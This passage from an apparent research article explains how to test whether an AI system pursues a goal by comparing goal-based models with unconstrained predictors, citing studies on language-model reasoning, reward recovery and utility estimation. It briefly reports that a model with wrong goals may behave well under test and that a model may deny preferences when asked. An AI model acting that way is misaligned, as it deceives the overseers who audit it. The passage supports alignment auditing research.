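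The device model predicts the triangle's path along the walls better than the goal-based model does, by 25.5 nats. (The paper's table gives a posterior that corresponds to 17.2, but the odds exceed 30 million to 1 either way.) Orseau and colleagues regard the path as typical of a system without a purpose, since a rule for turning at walls explains it. But the only goals in the comparison were the four balloons. A triangle patrolling the edge of the room, or looking for a way out, could have taken the same path and produced the same losses. The gap therefore shows that the balloon goals explain the path badly, but not whether the triangle had some other goal.

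The last row shows again why an observer should look at the losses as well as the posterior. For the random path, the posterior for the device is 92%, but a uniform guess would have a loss of 138.6 nats, lower than either model's. For the roundabout route, the posterior for the agent is 99.999%, although the triangle took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The agent model's loss on that route is 1.09 nats per step, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess, so a better predictor might have found much more order in the path.

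The device is a weak predictor because it receives so little information and must learn every context separately. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal device that includes every computable rule and gives more weight to shorter programs. Some of those programs plan routes to balloons, so the ideal device's total loss can exceed the agent's by only a fixed amount, however long the path. The gap per move therefore cannot stay below zero on a long record.

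### Reading the policy

Many trained systems calculate a probability for every action before choosing one. An observer who can read these probabilities does not have to train a predictor, because the policy itself is the best one possible. The expected gap was KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖q), where π is the agent's policy, p the goal-based model and q the unconstrained predictor. With q = π, the second term is zero:

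gap = average over h of KL(π‖p)

The observer reads the policy in many situations, fits the goal and β to some of them, and calculates the divergence in the rest. MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness measure also averages over a known policy.

Reading the policy removes both the predictor's error and the noise in the agent's choices. The window robot's policy diverges from the length-only model by 0.917 nats at each fork with a window and by 0.081 nats at each fork without one, so the only randomness left is in which forks come up. With 100 forks, the standard error falls from 0.063 to 0.033. Without reading the policy, the same improvement would take about 3.5 times as many forks. Rare behavior also becomes easier to find, because the observer can present a window fork and read the probabilities once instead of waiting for the robot to make several detours.

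However, the policy reflects the agent's habits and mistakes as well as its goals, so the gap will almost always be above zero, and the observer has to judge its size and cause. The result also depends on the situations tested. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong goals may behave well when that serves those goals, and the probabilities it shows in a test may differ from those it would show elsewhere.

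### Complications in language models

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so its policy seems easy to read. It is harder to read when the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, as many models now do.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, on a task that required it to cross a 9-by-9 grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The model typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning before each move. The researchers interrupted this reasoning at many points, made the model choose immediately and recorded the probabilities of the four moves. The move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35 during the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 during the last quarter.

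The gap therefore depends on when the observer reads the policy. Suppose a language model controls the careless robot, and its reasoning ends in favor of the shorter route 74% of the time, at random. Once the reasoning is complete, the choice is certain. An observer who reads the probabilities at that point finds a gap of 0.573 nats, even though no goal is missing. In general,

average gap after reasoning = gap of the averaged policy + information that the reasoning carries about the action

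The averaged policy gives each action's probability averaged over all the reasoning the model might have written, so the observer has to sample the reasoning many times in each situation. With too few samples, chance differences look like structure. With four actions and ten samples per situation, this can inflate the gap by about 0.15 nats.

Forcing the model to answer before it reasons avoids the sampling but measures a different policy. Before reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave the move it would eventually choose an average probability of 0.66 when that move was to the right, but only 0.14 when it was up or down. This suggests an initial bias to the right that the reasoning often overcame. The reasoning also strongly affects which move the model chooses. When Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the reasoning from another decision, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 to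 0.67 and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17.

The gap also depends on what counts as an action. If every token counts, small differences add up, and a gap of 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a 500-token answer. Much of that gap may come from wording. A goal of answering correctly gives the same value to "12" and "The answer is 12", so a goal-based model with no other information gives them equal probability. If the language model always writes the full sentence, the gap is 0.693 nats. The observer can avoid this by grouping answers with the same meaning, or by restricting the language model to a few options, such as moves in a grid.

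An unrestricted reward over texts can copy the policy, just as a reward over actions can, because the finished text records every action. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes language tasks as tree-shaped and deterministic. Each token leads to exactly one new text, and no other sequence of tokens leads to the same text. A prediction gap is therefore possible only if the observer limits the reward to certain features of the text or defines it over something else, such as the events the text describes.

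### Rewards for trained behavior

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a goal that they had trained into language models. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a toxicity classifier, to make models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters write less toxic text. They then paired continuations of the same prompt, one from the trained model and one from the original.

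In their goal-based model, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model calculates from the text. The probability that the trained model's continuation is the preferred one depends on the difference in reward:

P(preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))

Here, α is a constant that plays the role of β. On held-out pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the inferred reward scored the trained model's continuation higher 75% of the time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the goal was helpfulness, both figures were about 73%.

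Bou and colleagues did not compare this with an unconstrained predictor of the same pairs. The remaining quarter could be pairs that nobody could tell apart, because the two models often write similar things, or it could reflect an effect of training that the features miss. Reading both models' probabilities would help to settle this. For each continuation, the observer calculates

log(trained model's probability / original model's probability)

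and picks the continuation with the higher value. No other method can be more accurate on average, provided the probabilities are those used to generate the text.

Bou and colleagues also added the data in five rounds and found that the posterior over the weights narrowed, which they take as evidence that the goal was becoming less ambiguous. But with this formula, new data can only narrow a properly fitted posterior, even if the features leave out something important, so the narrowing is not evidence that the features can express the goal. Five rounds of fitting gave a far narrower posterior than one round, but slightly lower held-out accuracy (75.2% versus 76.0%).

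Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, came closer to the full comparison. They assume that training changed the original model's probabilities according to a reward:

trained model's probability ∝ original model's probability × exp(β × reward)

This handles much of the wording problem, because the original model already accounts for grammar and style, and the reward only has to account for what training changed. A network with 98 million parameters represents the reward and learns by picking out the trained model's response from a set that also has four from the original model.

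Beigi and colleagues had trained the models on known rewards, so they could compare the inferred rewards with the true ones. The two ranked responses similarly, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.89. The researchers then used the inferred reward to train a new model from the original one and measured how far it was from the trained model. They also tried imitation learning (behavioral cloning), which fine-tuned the original model on the trained model's responses, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raised the probability of those responses relative to the original model's, without a separate reward network.

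| Model | Divergence from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0458 |
| Imitation learning | 0.0442 |
| Inferred reward | 0.024 |
| DPO | 0.018 |

The difference between imitation and the inferred reward would be a predictive gap of about −0.02. But imitation removed only 3% of the original divergence, so it was a poor estimate of what an unconstrained predictor could achieve. DPO, which can represent any change in the policy, removed 61%, compared with 48% for the inferred reward. This suggests a small positive gap, although the inferred reward may also have done worse because of the extra step of training a new model on it. The divergences also average over the new model's responses instead of the trained model's, so they are not held-out losses. Beigi and colleagues made the comparison to show that their method works, not to look for a missing goal.

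A small gap would also have been weak evidence here, because such a large reward network can fit almost any change in behavior. To find out what the reward contains, Beigi and colleagues split it into simpler features and looked for those that were unusually strong in examples of known bad behavior, such as needlessly long answers. They acknowledge that this method requires knowing what to look for, which limits its use for unexpected behavior.

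### Utilities for described events

The rewards in Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, concern described events instead of the model's own text. The researchers asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Their goal-based model gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts

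P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They fitted the utilities to some of the choices and tested whether the utilities predicted the more common answer in others. Accuracy rose with the size of the language model, which they interpret as evidence that larger models have more coherent values.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested predictors that calculate the utilities from the language model's internal activity, but these too assume a utility for each outcome. They did not compare the fit with that of an unconstrained predictor. Accuracy at predicting the more common answer also ignores how strong a preference is. If the language model chooses an answer 95% of the time, a utility model that predicts 55% counts as correct, but its expected log loss is 0.41 nats per choice higher than if it had predicted 95%.

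Because this model gives every outcome its own utility, it can fit any consistent preference among outcomes, including one that the observer would never have listed. It mainly rules out contradictory preferences. Suppose a language model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, each with probability 0.9. If all three outcomes have equal variance, the best fit gives each choice a probability of 0.5, and the gap is 0.368 nats. Such cycles made up less than 1% of the sampled triples in the largest language models.

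To find a missing goal, an observer has to compare these free utilities with those that a short list of goals would allow. The utilities of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers note that a model may deny such a preference if asked directly. If the observer's only candidate goal were to save as many lives as possible, the free utilities should predict GPT-4o's choices better than that goal would.

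Some of the regularity in the answers came from a habit of favoring one letter when the model had no clear preference. GPT-4o tended to answer "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers, which made the utilities more accurate on held-out choices. They conclude that the habit is a way of expressing indifference. An unconstrained predictor of the raw answers would learn the habit. If a model always answered "A" when indifferent, the gap between that predictor and a goal-based model would be 0.693 nats on each such question. Averaging the answers over both orders before scoring either predictor removes this gap.

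The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is a harder test than predicting more answers of the same kind, but without an unconstrained predictor for comparison, the result does not show how many of the other answers were predictable.

### The missing comparison

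As of December 2026, no published study appears to have scored both candidate goals and an unconstrained predictor on the same held-out choices by a language model. Okcu and colleagues came close. They used the language model's internal activity to fit a value to each position in the grid, then predicted that the model would tend to move toward higher values. At positions left out of the fitting, this method predicted 29% of the moves the model made without reasoning and 45% of those it made after reasoning, compared with 25% for random guessing. (The gap in their title is the value a model loses by not taking the best move given what it seems to believe about its position, not a gap in prediction.)

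These low figures do not show that a goal is missing. In a second grid with four rooms, a similar value model predicted 45% of the language model's moves, but 96% when the researchers replaced those moves with the best possible ones. The value model could therefore represent the goal of finishing quickly. At 77% of the points where the researchers interrupted the language model's reasoning, its preferred move was one of the best for that goal. Assuming that the language model had this goal might have predicted its moves better than the fitted values did. If so, the fitting failed, and the low accuracy is weak evidence about the language model's goals.

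Some existing data would support the full comparison. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used the utility method of Mazeika and colleagues on 144 scenarios. It collected ten answers for each of the 10,296 possible pairs and treated the accuracy of the utilities as a measure of coherence. A lookup table and a set of utilities could each be fitted to nine answers per pair and tested on the tenth. The table would lose roughly 0.06 nats per answer because it has so little data for each pair, so a gap smaller than that could go unnoticed. Where the language model provides answer probabilities, reading them directly would avoid this loss.
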